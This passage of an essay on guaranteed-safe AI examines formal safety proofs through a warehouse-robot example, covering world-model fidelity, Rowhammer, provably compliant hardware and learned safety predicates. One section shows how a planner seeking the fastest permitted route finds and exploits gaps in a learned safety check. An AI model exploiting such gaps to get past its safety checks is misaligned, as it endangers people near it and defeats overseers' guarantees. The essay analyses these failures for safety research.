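Barwise also thought that slightly inaccurate axioms give slightly inaccurate conclusions, provided the world is continuous enough. This holds for the robot's numbers: if the aisle's highest occupancy rate, q, is 0.21 rather than 0.20, the bound worsens from one violation in 10,001 trips to one in about 9,400. But it doesn't hold for the terms "busy" and "clear", where a small error about how high people stand can make the reading wrong. If a worker climbs one more rung so that both feet are above the beam, the sensor's reading changes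 from "busy" to "clear" although the worker is still in the aisle.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson says that Fetzer's argument defeats only someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He accepts that theorems about the world are theorems about models of it. People use the models to make predictions and then check those predictions, as they have done with Newton's laws. But he doesn't think testing can replace proof, because computer systems can fail unpredictably. Someone who has driven a car for a short while can guess how it will manage a steep hill, but a computer system may be like a car that drives beautifully and then explodes when exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

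### Five limitations for guaranteed-safe AI

The old argument returned in 2024 in a dispute over guaranteed-safe AI. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Steve Omohundro (2024), a co-author of the position paper, told a mailing list that he had met a lot of misunderstanding about how physics, engineering models and proofs fit together. Jobst Heitzig replied that people can only prove things about a formal model, and every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what is guaranteed. He suggested reasoning about the worst case, as the robot's proof does for the probabilities.

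A longer critique from the same dispute sets out five limitations:

1. Nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best there will be proofs about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars for internal faults, for example, but proved nothing about the landing.
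2. Nobody will obtain strong proofs about threats that are hard to model, which include most of the ones that worry people. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a patient would take a simulation of the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes.
3. The data needed to start such simulations will not be available soon. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.
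4. AI will not remove these obstacles in time. Systems as good as human experts would join experts who have already worked on the problems for decades, and superintelligent systems would arrive after the threats.
5. A proof about a physical machine needs intensive and continuous inspection to go with it, because nobody can easily show that the machine in the room is the one that the proof describes.

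The first limitation restates the general argument and adds that the approximations will be rough. The next two are practical claims about particular sciences, and they concern how faithful a model is more than what its terms mean. The prediction about AI is the most likely to become outdated, but it concerned modelling and specification, and the critique already accepted that AI would help with proofs.

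The last limitation raises a problem that the robot example has so far avoided. The certificate is about a policy π, and the owners have assumed that the robot on the warehouse floor follows π. It may have an older version of the software, or a technician may have replaced the sensor with a cheaper one. Let η be the probability that the robot making a given trip isn't the robot described in the proof. With δ for the probability of a false-safe error, as before, and correct probabilities in the model, the bound becomes

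P(real violation) ≤ 1/10,001 + δ + η

If one robot in 500 in a large fleet runs old software that nobody has analysed, a trip by a randomly chosen robot has η = 0.002. The bound is then about 0.0021, or 21 times the owners' limit, even if δ is zero. Viper had a mild form of this problem. According to Cohn, the manufacturers and the verifiers seem to have worked from different design documents.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let parties who barely trust each other check that a system meets an agreed specification, and compare this with the checks that made several nuclear treaties possible. The comparison also supports the critics' argument, because countries verify nuclear treaties by sending inspectors and monitoring sites, and a certificate doesn't remove the need for either. People who use a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on, even though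 they can recheck the proof.

The position paper's partial answer is hardware that erases its private keys if someone tampers with it. If a device still has its key, then presumably nobody has opened it. This narrows the question of whether it is the right machine to whether the tamper sensor works, which engineers can study in a laboratory. But they still have to do that study, and it will produce evidence about a physical object rather than a proof.

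### Replies to the critique

Supporters replied that the critique was directed at a more ambitious proposal than theirs. The virus example partly supports this reply. Dalrymple and colleagues list a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a near-term project. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can check each order against the list without anyone having to simulate a human body.

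However, the same paper also describes a screening system that should reject any sequence usable for producing pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that harm health. Its world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which requires much of the biology that the critics say is missing. Checking sequences against the list is far easier to tie to the physical world, but it lets unlisted dangerous sequences through.

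The critique also overstates the guarantee being proposed. It says supporters mostly hope for a failure rate of zero, but the position paper's definition also allows an upper limit on the probability of failure or, in some cases, an estimate of that limit.

The position paper, which appeared before the critique, offers a broader reply in its response to the worry that the world is too complex to model. It argues that every method for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

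The first half of this is true of testing. A developer who infers from a million safe miles that a car is safe assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did, but Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. A written model at least gives critics specific assumptions to challenge.

But a world model makes only some assumptions explicit. The robot's model includes the assumption that the sensor misses at most four people in 10,000, so an auditor can dispute that figure, but it doesn't include the assumption that a worker on a ladder counts as being in the aisle. That assumption belongs in a designation, which the definition of guaranteed-safe AI doesn't require. The reply therefore addresses doubts about numbers better than doubts about what the model's terms refer to.

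Dalrymple and colleagues add that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans. They reason that if the world is predictable enough for such plans to succeed, it should be predictable enough to model. This may underestimate how much planning differs from proving safety. A planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The proof also needs a model that includes a term for "harm", which a planner's model can leave out.

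Supporters have also pointed out that cryptography and aircraft control provide useful guarantees from imperfect models. A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who can break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible. That belief may be wrong, and the proof doesn't apply to a thief who photographs the password. People still find such proofs useful because they know which failures to watch for.

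These examples are good evidence that a guarantee doesn't need a perfect model, but weaker evidence that the method will extend to harm in general. The main terms in cryptography, such as "key" and "message", apply to strings of digits, which a machine can almost always recognise. Aircraft controllers mostly use quantities that instruments measure, such as speed and load. Even so, the engineers of the A320 found no combination of load and wheel speed that meant "on the ground" in every landing. Smith similarly distinguished domains where people have already agreed on the relevant objects and their relations, such as warehouse inventories and flight paths, from domains where they haven't, such as negotiation.

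### What the proof is worth

Fetzer did not think verification was useless. In his reply to the ten researchers, he wrote that people shouldn't pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. Smith called a proof added insurance at best, but he valued the attempt to write one because it forces programmers to spell out their model and exposes many simple mistakes.

The robot's guarantee can be written in a form that respects these criticisms:

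the theorem about m, safe binding, a faithful model, the right robot ⊢ the bound holds in the warehouse

As in Jackson's scheme, the verifier can check the deduction, but the owners need evidence for the three premises that come after the theorem. No further proof can remove that need, because the terms in a proof that the binding is safe would also have to be tied to the world. The argument therefore establishes that binding needs support from outside deduction.

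The guarantee can still be useful. It would be worthless only if nobody could gather good evidence for the premises, or if someone who had that evidence would gain nothing from the proof, and neither is true in the warehouse example.

Suppose the owners had no model and relied on trial runs. To be 95% confident that violations happen on fewer than one trip in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trips without a violation, in aisles where people were working. With the model, they can test the sensor separately while the robot stands still. If it detects people about 7,500 times in a row, they can be equally confident that its miss rate is below 0.0004. The warehouse's records can show how often the aisle is busy. The proof then combines the two figures into a bound on the risk of a violation per trip.

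The model is also useful when something changes. If the packing benches move into the aisle and q rises to 0.5, the owners can no longer learn much from the old trial runs. But they can calculate from the equation that the robot still meets the limit if its sensor misses no more than about one person in 10,000, so they know how good a replacement sensor has to be.

But the sensor test also has a gap, because somebody has to choose the 7,500 cases. The owners will put a volunteer on a ladder only if they have already decided that people on ladders count, or if somebody thinks to ask.

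## Terms defined through physics

A more ambitious plan than testing a sensor on chosen cases is to start from the laws of physics, which nobody has to choose. Engineers would describe the aisle and everything in it at the most basic physical level, then prove that their simpler model is faithful to that description.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can read, and at Level 3, human experts have audited all of it. A Level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with stronger models for the machinery than for the people around it, and they call the physics-based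 approach "very ambitious".

### What makes an abstraction sound

A footnote in the position paper gives the condition. Let X be the set of detailed states, and let f be the detailed law of motion, which takes each state to a probability distribution over the next one. Let A be the set of states in the simpler model, and g that model's law of motion. The relation a assigns to each detailed state the simple states that represent it, as ρ did for the warehouse. The abstraction is sound if

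f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

This expression must be read from left to right. The left side means "let the real system move, then translate the result", and the right side means "translate first, then let the model move". Mathematicians often read such expressions from right to left, but here that would mean applying a before f, and f doesn't accept the simple states that a produces. The sign ⪯ requires the model's side to allow everything on the real side. Leaving probabilities out, this means that every real successor, once abstracted, must be among the successors that the abstract model allows.

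Suppose a robot drives down an aisle and covers between 0.4 and 0.6 metres at each step. The model ignores its exact position and records only which one-metre cell it is in. Cell 0 runs from 0 up to 1 metre, cell 1 from 1 up to 2, and so on. Each cell may lead to itself or to the next:

g(k) = {k, k + 1}

If the robot's real position is in cell k, it is at least k metres and less than k + 1 metres from the start. After one step it is at least k + 0.4 metres and less than k + 1.6 metres from the start, so it is in cell k or cell k + 1. The model allows both, so the abstraction is sound.

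The safety proof is now short. The cell number rises by at most one per step, so a robot that starts in cell 0 can get no further than cell 8 in 8 steps and cannot reach cell 9. Because the abstraction is sound, the real robot can't reach it either, wherever in cell 0 it started and however its steps varied.

Because the model is so simple, it allows things that never happen. The real robot starts less than 1 metre along and travels at most 4.8 metres, so it always stops short of 5.8 metres. It therefore never enters cell 7, but the owners can't prove that from this model. They can't even prove that the robot ever leaves cell 0. Ten-centimetre cells would give them the 5.8-metre limit exactly, but they would need ten times as many cells, or a thousand times as many if the model had to divide space in three dimensions.

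The proof also depends on the figures 0.4 and 0.6. If the robot can skid 1.2 metres on a wet floor, a step from 0.9 metres can end at 2.1 metres, in cell 2. The model doesn't include that move from cell 0, so the abstraction is unsound and the theorem no longer covers the robot. At Level 4, engineers would derive the two figures from the physics of the motor, the wheels and the floor instead of taking them from trial runs.

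### Soundness and the word "occupied"

So far the model contains no people. Suppose the owners label cell 9 "occupied" and every other cell "clear". The theorem then implies that the robot never enters an occupied cell in its first 8 steps. If the worker is actually in cell 4, the robot may still hit them. The abstraction is still sound, because the soundness condition covers positions and steps but not labels.

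Adding the worker to the model doesn't solve this. Let w be 1 when somebody has a foot on the aisle floor, and let the model allow w to change or stay the same at every step. The model then allows whatever the worker does next, so it is a sound abstraction of the worker's movements, even relative to the most detailed physics anyone could write. But w is still 0 when the worker is on a ladder in the aisle.

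The condition compares two laws of motion using an assumed translation from real states to model states. A Level 4 proof would therefore establish fidelity, but the binding would still be a human decision unless someone could define "occupied" in terms of physics.

### Rowhammer

Proving fidelity from physics would still prevent some serious failures. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. Programmers assume that reading an address returns whatever a program last wrote there, and that using one address never changes the value at another.

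The second rule is false for most memory chips. An attacker who rapidly accesses one row many thousands of times can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips, and denser memory is more vulnerable. Security researchers call this Rowhammer, and attacks based on it can expose cryptographic keys.

A correctness proof doesn't protect a program if it relies on the second rule. For example, a verified program might store a 0 at address b to record that a user is not an administrator, and provably never change it without checking a password. An attacker could still turn the 0 into a 1 by repeatedly accessing the adjacent row of memory, without writing to b or guessing the password. The program's logic would contain no mistake, and the proof would still be valid for the memory it describes.

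The model of memory contains bits but no charge. In the real chip, b can flip in the next state, but the model allows only successors in which b keeps its value, so the abstraction is unsound. The binding was correct, since "the bit at b" had its intended meaning. If engineers had tried to derive the two rules from the physics of the chip, the proof would have failed, and they might have found the leak before an attacker did.

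However, they would have needed to start from a deep enough level, because an engineer who treats every cell as perfectly isolated can derive both rules and miss the leak again. Omohundro thinks a full solution will probably need a model of the chip's electromagnetism and materials. Engineers might use that model to find every dangerous access pattern and translate programs into versions that never produce them. He considers the existing fixes crude, and attackers have found ways around them.

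### Provably compliant hardware

Dalrymple and colleagues cite attacks through hardware as a reason to extend guarantees down to the physical level. They take the plan for doing so from Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which proposes building up from simple physical devices that provably meet a formal specification. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said that "provable" here means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, not that a judge would be convinced.

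| Layer | What it provably does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant hardware | Meets a formal specification as a physical device | A lock that opens only for the correct key |
| Proof-carrying code | Comes with a proof that running it meets a specification | A program whose proof the processor checks before running it |
| Provable contract | Uses secure hardware to check a rule before an action | A drone that will not take off without a safety proof |
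| Provable meta-contract | Limits how people can create or change contracts | A voting procedure for updating the drone's rules |

Each layer relies on the one below. If a processor can run only code that carries a valid proof, the restriction works like a law of nature for the software. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to terrorists who want an AI system to design a virus. Data centres would not run uncertified AI programs, and neither the design system nor the DNA synthesiser would produce anything without a proof of safety.

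Much of the lowest layer doesn't exist yet, and the proposal lists it among its open problems. Tegmark and Omohundro say that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system, so someone must bound the error and work out how it affects the device's behaviour. They also want proof that a device's sensors would detect every physically possible attack, including those using heat, radiation or magnetic fields. One known attack adds a hidden capacitor to a chip at the factory. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. Like Rowhammer, this attack relies on electrical charge that the digital description of the chip leaves out.

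Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. The inference works if the axioms describe the machine completely, but it can fail if they don't, as the cell model shows. That model cannot be used to prove that the robot ever leaves cell 0, but the real robot always leaves by its third step. A missing proof may therefore mean that an attacker can violate the property, or only that the model is too coarse.

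Omohundro later made a more modest claim in reply to critics, arguing that if a system guarantees a property, there is a proof of it, and that writing the proof down is useful where it's practical. He denied that formal methods could guarantee every safety property people might want.

Progress since then has been easier to see in software than in locks or sensors. Tegmark's 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI systems' success rate at verifying programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the systems also had to write the program, they succeeded 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal. This work is valuable, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can prove things about physical devices such as motors.

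### Whether known physics is complete enough

A proof based on physical laws is only as reliable as those laws. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* claimed that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physicists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, at least for everyday purposes, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021).

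The everyday world supervenes on a theory's particles and fields if nothing in everyday life could be different unless something about them were different too. Carroll's theory is the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. It is an effective field theory, which means it specifies the energies and strengths of interaction at which it applies. Carroll argues that once experiments have tested such a theory within some range, people can be confident that it will stay accurate there. Omohundro puts the upper limit of the tested range at about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts and reactions in the sun about 10⁸, so a lock or a memory chip should be far inside the tested range.

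A commenter in the same discussion said they would bet against this at pretty high odds, because they expected at least one common experience to depend on physics that nobody yet understands. The commenter argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts about turbulence or most manufacturing, so a conflict there could go unnoticed. Newton's theory of gravity also looked fine until relativity showed that some errors people had attributed to measurement followed a pattern. The commenter added that cosmic rays bring very high energies into everyday life.

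Omohundro replied that most cosmic rays carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ electronvolts. Detectors have recorded a few above 10¹⁹, but an attacker could hardly produce one, since the Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of magnets to reach about 10¹³. Another participant pointed out that two very different ways of measuring the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, agree to about one part in 100 million. An unknown force strong enough to affect a glass of water would almost certainly have disturbed measurements like these.

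Omohundro's argument seems the stronger one for safety proofs. The sceptic may be right that some everyday effect will turn out to need new physics to explain it, but an error too small for anyone to have noticed will usually fit within a margin like the one between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. The exception is when an adversary looks for the error and amplifies it. Omohundro accepts that advanced AI systems may do this, and wants to use current theory to calculate how much time and energy they would need.

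*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this worry: their specification would require the system to stay within the conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. A new theory would then have to agree with the old one wherever the proof applied.

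The completeness of the laws matters less than it first appears. Carroll claims only that physicists understand one level of physics within a limited range, not that physics is nearly finished. People can accept that claim and still have no way to get from the Core Theory to a model of a forklift.

### The cost of deriving a model

Dalrymple and colleagues name the "immense computational complexity" of such models as one of the main challenges. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and in quantum mechanics, describing even 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The participant who defended Carroll's view conceded that direct calculation from quarks seemed to have reached nuclei with about two particles, compared with the 16 in an oxygen nucleus.

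Omohundro replies that a proof doesn't need a simulation. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys

m·(d²x/dt²) = −k·x

where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. It follows from this equation that the total energy E, which is ½mv² + ½kx² at speed v, never changes. The weight can therefore never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, that is 10 centimetres, and the limit holds forever although nobody has calculated the weight's path. Critics doubted that anything so neat exists for a large neural network. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still constrain it and prove that the constraints hold.

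The other reply is to work in layers. Scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules, molecules as made of atoms, and atoms as made of particles, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to formalise this hierarchy. The definition of soundness suits the plan, because sound abstractions can be stacked. Suppose a second relation b translates the states of A into a still simpler model with law of motion h, and that g ∘ b ⪯ b ∘ h. Then

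f ∘ a ∘ b ⪯ a ∘ g ∘ b ⪯ a ∘ b ∘ h

so the simplest model is a sound abstraction of the most detailed one. One team could prove the step from atoms to steel and another the step from steel to wheels, and neither would need to repeat the other's work.

The first problem with the layers is that each may add slack, as the one-metre cells did. A standard example from interval arithmetic is the expression x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term treats the two x's as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into ten pieces narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1 but takes ten times the computation. Better methods give tighter ranges, and a strong AI prover may find the exact answer, but over many layers loose bounds can widen until they exclude nothing.

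The other problem is that many of the steps have not been proved. The sceptic about Carroll's claim pointed out that physicists make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often choose them by looking at measurements of the larger system. In the sceptic's view, someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict details such as ice VII, an unusual ice that water forms under high pressure. The defender of Carroll's view replied that each approximation drops something specific, so a physicist can check whether the omission matters by doing a slightly more accurate calculation.

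Both descriptions are probably fair, but such a check is weaker than the proof Level 4 requires. If one step in the chain from particles to wheels relies on measurement, the model at the top has strong evidence behind it but isn't a theorem of fundamental physics. In practice, the figures 0.4 and 0.6 would come from an engineering model tested on real floors.

### Starting conditions

Laws of motion describe how one state leads to another, but somebody still has to supply the first state. The theorem about cell 9 assumes the robot starts in cell 0. If it actually starts in cell 1, the same law of motion allows it to reach cell 9 on the eighth step.

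Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans presumably depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. For example, a peanut protein obeys the same physical laws in everyone's body, but it nourishes most people and can kill a few who are allergic to it. Both kinds of body are consistent with physics, so researchers can learn which kinds exist, and how common they are, only by examining people.

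A proof can allow for some uncertainty about the starting conditions. If the owners know only that the robot begins somewhere in cells 0 to 3, they can still prove that it will not reach cell 12 in 8 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for biology, with the starting conditions inferred from data and a cautious allowance for uncertainty. The range is difficult to choose, because one that covers every human body physics permits would include bodies that almost any substance could harm, and no medicine would pass. A useful range has to exclude some bodies, for reasons that come from observation.

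Even machines that people design have this problem. Mechanical engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but Omohundro notes that an adversary who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. The laws governing steel still hold, but the beam isn't made of the steel the engineers assumed. Similarly, a physical model of Rowhammer could show how charge leaks between rows in general, but which cells in a particular chip are weakest depends on tiny manufacturing variations.

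In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk critical of guaranteed-safe AI, the speaker objects that a world model only moves the problem around, and would rather ask directly which threats are worrying and why. Level 4 is the most complete answer to this objection proposed so far, because it would make part of the match between model and world a theorem. But the theorem would cover only how states change, and the states themselves would still have to be measured.

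### Picking a lock, occupying an aisle

Even if engineers knew the laws of physics and the starting state, and had enough computing power to calculate where every particle in the aisle was, they would still need to work out whether the aisle was occupied.

If Carroll is right, the particles and fields determine whether a person is in the aisle, apart from borderline cases. Some set of microscopic states is then the set in which a person is there, but knowing that the set exists doesn't tell anyone how to describe it. A living body constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings, and no two bodies have the same arrangement of atoms. A shop dummy can match a person in shape and weight. The definition would have to include all the bodies and none of the dummies, and no single physical quantity separates them. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) raises doubts even about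 the premise that large things depend on small ones. It suggests that people believe this because they have seen, for example, cloth woven from threads, and that such intuitions may not hold at the scales of quantum field theory.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't have a definition of "Don't harm humans", but say that work on provable safety can start without one. They would begin with properties that are easier to specify, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

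A mechanical lock ought to be another easy case. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) propose, among other projects, a lock that provably can't be picked mechanically. A critic bet one of the position paper's co-authors $10,000 to $1,000 that no such lock would be built. To win, the co-author needed a verified design and at least three physical locks by the end of 2026, and experts then had to try and fail to pick the locks by the end of 2027.

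Other readers asked what "picking" meant, and one asked about an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts that change depth. Omohundro answered that a security claim always concerns a specified class of attackers, and that for the most secure systems this class should include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. He would also separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that attackers could learn nothing about the correct key by probing the inside of the lock.

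A specification that covers every physical agent doesn't need to define "pick", but it also covers someone with a drill. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. The specification therefore has to distinguish opening a lock from breaking it, or define what should happen when it breaks. For some dangerous materials, they suggest a device that destroys the contents when it detects an intruder. That rule is easier to state in physical terms, but it would not suit an ordinary front door.

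The warehouse's owners could similarly avoid defining "person" by counting the aisle as occupied whenever it contains anything except racks, stock and air. This rule would cover a worker on a ladder but would also cause some false alarms. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative predicates of this sort, which are sufficient for safety without being necessary. They look like the most promising use of physics for binding, because sensors can measure volume and position far more easily than they can recognise a person.

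The broad term still has to cover every person the robot could hurt. A worker in the next aisle might reach through the shelves for a box, and the arm would stay inside the space the owners have set aside for racks and stock. The owners would have to watch people work to find out whether this happens.

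## Terms learned from data

The warehouse's owners could label thousands of scenes "occupied" or "clear" and train a neural network on them to decide every new case, instead of trying to write down what counts as an occupied aisle. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this in guaranteed-safe AI, at Level 4 of a scale of safety specifications that runs from 0 to 7. At that level, people write the specification in logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of its terms, as "learned bindings" of human concepts to physical states. Level 4 ranks above hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and below specifications whose every part a person has audited.

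### A network inside a formula

A very small network is enough to show how this works. Suppose the model's state records the heights, in metres, of the highest and lowest points of whatever is in the aisle, t and b. The network computes

N(t, b) = t − 1.3 − c·b

where training sets the numbers 1.3 and c. The learned predicate occupied_N is true when N(t, b) is above 0, and it enters the temporal formula like any other predicate:

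G ¬(in_aisle ∧ occupied_N)

A real network would have millions of numbers and might take a three-dimensional scan as input, but it would still be a fixed calculation that a verifier can run or bound. Suppose the robot measures t and b exactly, enters only when N(t, b) is 0 or less, and ends its trip on entry, before anything else moves. Then, for any value of c, the robot is never in the aisle while t − 1.3 − c·b is above 0. The proof is one line long, because occupied_N is false whenever the robot enters.

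Suppose that everyone in the training examples stood on the floor and was at least 1.5 metres tall, and that everything else was a box on the floor no higher than 1.1 metres. Since b was 0 in every example, the examples do not constrain c, and the network labels them all correctly whether c is 0 or 2. Then a worker climbs a ladder, with feet at 1.5 metres and head at 3.2. With c = 0 the network returns 1.9, which means "occupied". With c = 2 it returns −1.1, so the robot enters and hits the ladder even though the theorem is true.

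More examples of the same kind would not help. Dalrymple and colleagues report a similar problem in reward learning, where researchers try to infer a person's preferences as a numerical score. Even unlimited data from most sources does not determine the score uniquely. As a partial remedy, they mention having AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. A search for states where c = 0 and c = 2 disagree would soon find something shaped like a worker on a ladder, and the owners could say which answer they want. This is an advantage over a sensor test, which requires somebody to think of the ladder first. The remedy works only if at least one candidate is right about the case and the owners can judge it when they see it.

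### A planner that exploits mistakes

A predicate that is accurate on average can still fail badly once a planner uses it to choose. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 routes for the robot, 100 of which are unsafe. The predicate passes every safe route, and passes each unsafe one with probability 1%, independently of the others. If somebody picks a route at random, the chance that it is unsafe and also passes is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the risk the owners will accept. But the chance that at least one of the 100 unsafe routes passes is

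1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Unsafe routes tend to be fast because they cut through aisles where people are working. If every unsafe route is faster than every safe one, a planner that picks the fastest permitted route will choose an unsafe one whenever one is permitted. The risk is then 63%. The planner doesn't have to be hostile, since the owners asked for the fastest permitted route.

A trained network normally gives the same answer to the same input every time. The 63% is therefore the chance that this network has a gap among the 100 routes. If it has one, the planner will find it on every trip. With ten times as many routes of both kinds, a gap is almost certain. To bring the risk for the original 10,000 routes back down to 1 in 10,000, the error rate on each unsafe route would have to be about one in a million. To be 95% confident of that error rate, the owners would need roughly three million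 unsafe test cases in a row without a mistake.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. If one blind spot, such as ladders, causes all of them, the 100 unsafe routes pass together or not at all, and the risk is 1%. If the errors never coincide, exactly one unsafe route always passes, and the risk is 100%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the risk.

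Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to hold up against a system that is good at planning. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a blog post on learning human values, makes the stronger claim that an approximation of what people value is almost never good enough to optimise.

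A safety specification is less exposed to this than a score that a system tries to maximize. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so it gains nothing by looking safer than that. But the pressure in the warehouse comes from the other goal, speed, and a yes-or-no constraint doesn't remove it. The owners could reduce it by having the planner pick at random from the routes that pass, which restores a risk of about 1 in 10,000 but wastes most of the planning. As a compromise, the planner could pick at random from the fastest 1,000 that pass. On average one unsafe route passes, so the risk would be at most about 1 in 1,000.

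### Models that divide the world differently

A person chose the inputs t and b for the small network. But when a world model is learned, training also determines its internal variables, and perhaps none of them matches "person" or "aisle".

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) writes that an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new model. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model can describe. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not include atoms.

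De Blanc tried out a remedy on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can tell whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program searched for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. The best of ten runs translated the cells like this:

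| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal can still be translated, because the new right end corresponds to the old one. A prohibition would be harder to translate. If the agent had to stay out of the old cell 2, the new cell 3 would be forbidden with probability one half, and a specification that avoided this risk would have to forbid both new cells 2 and 3.

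De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The example is also easy because the agent can see the right end of the corridor. The translation uses only how states change and what the sensors read. If "person" and "obstacle at knee height" behave alike in both models, the method provides no basis for choosing between them. Putnam's swapped meanings are an extreme case of the same problem.

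In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes the difficulty to what people value. People care mostly about latent variables, which a model infers instead of observing directly. For example, they want a stranger to be happy, not just to look happy in a photograph. But a latent variable is part of a particular model and may correspond to nothing outside it. It is unclear, for instance, what an AI system should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The problem is to determine which features of the world, or of another model, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means.

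Wentworth also describes how a system that learns without solving this problem may go wrong. The system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give a low rank to any world where mass graves appear in the news, but overlook killings that no picture shows. The system may conclude that people prefer killings to stay out of the news. Similarly, a "harm" predicate trained on accident reports may become a predicate for *reported* accidents.

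The problem is probably milder for the warehouse than for ghosts. Wentworth thinks that "tree" refers to a pattern so widespread and useful for prediction that even an alien would notice it. "Person" is presumably similar, and a good learned model of a warehouse will probably represent people somehow, since they move the stock. Somebody still has to find that representation and check which cases it covers.

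### Models built around physical quantities

Engineers can avoid part of the mismatch by deciding beforehand what a learned model's variables stand for. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, survey recent world models and criticise the habit of judging them by how realistic their video looks. A model can generate convincing footage of a glass that shatters before it hits anything. They favour models with built-in physical structure. One such model, PIN-WM, contains equations for the motion of rigid bodies, so training only has to find the physical quantities in those equations.

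A simple example illustrates the benefit. Suppose engineers train such a model on footage of the robot braking from 2 metres per second and stopping in half a metre. The stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between wheels and floor. Training therefore has to find only μ, which is about 0.41. The model then predicts a stopping distance of about 1.1 metres from 3 metres per second, a speed not in the footage. An engineer can also check μ directly by dragging a locked wheel across the floor with a spring balance, whereas the numbers inside an ordinary video generator can't be checked this way.

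This improves fidelity and ties the term μ to the world. It does little to ground "person", since rigid-body equations apply equally to a worker and a mannequin. Other models in the survey learn more abstract variables. V-JEPA, for example, makes its predictions in an internal space. Chen and Zhu report that principles such as object permanence can emerge there, but the variables are unlabelled.

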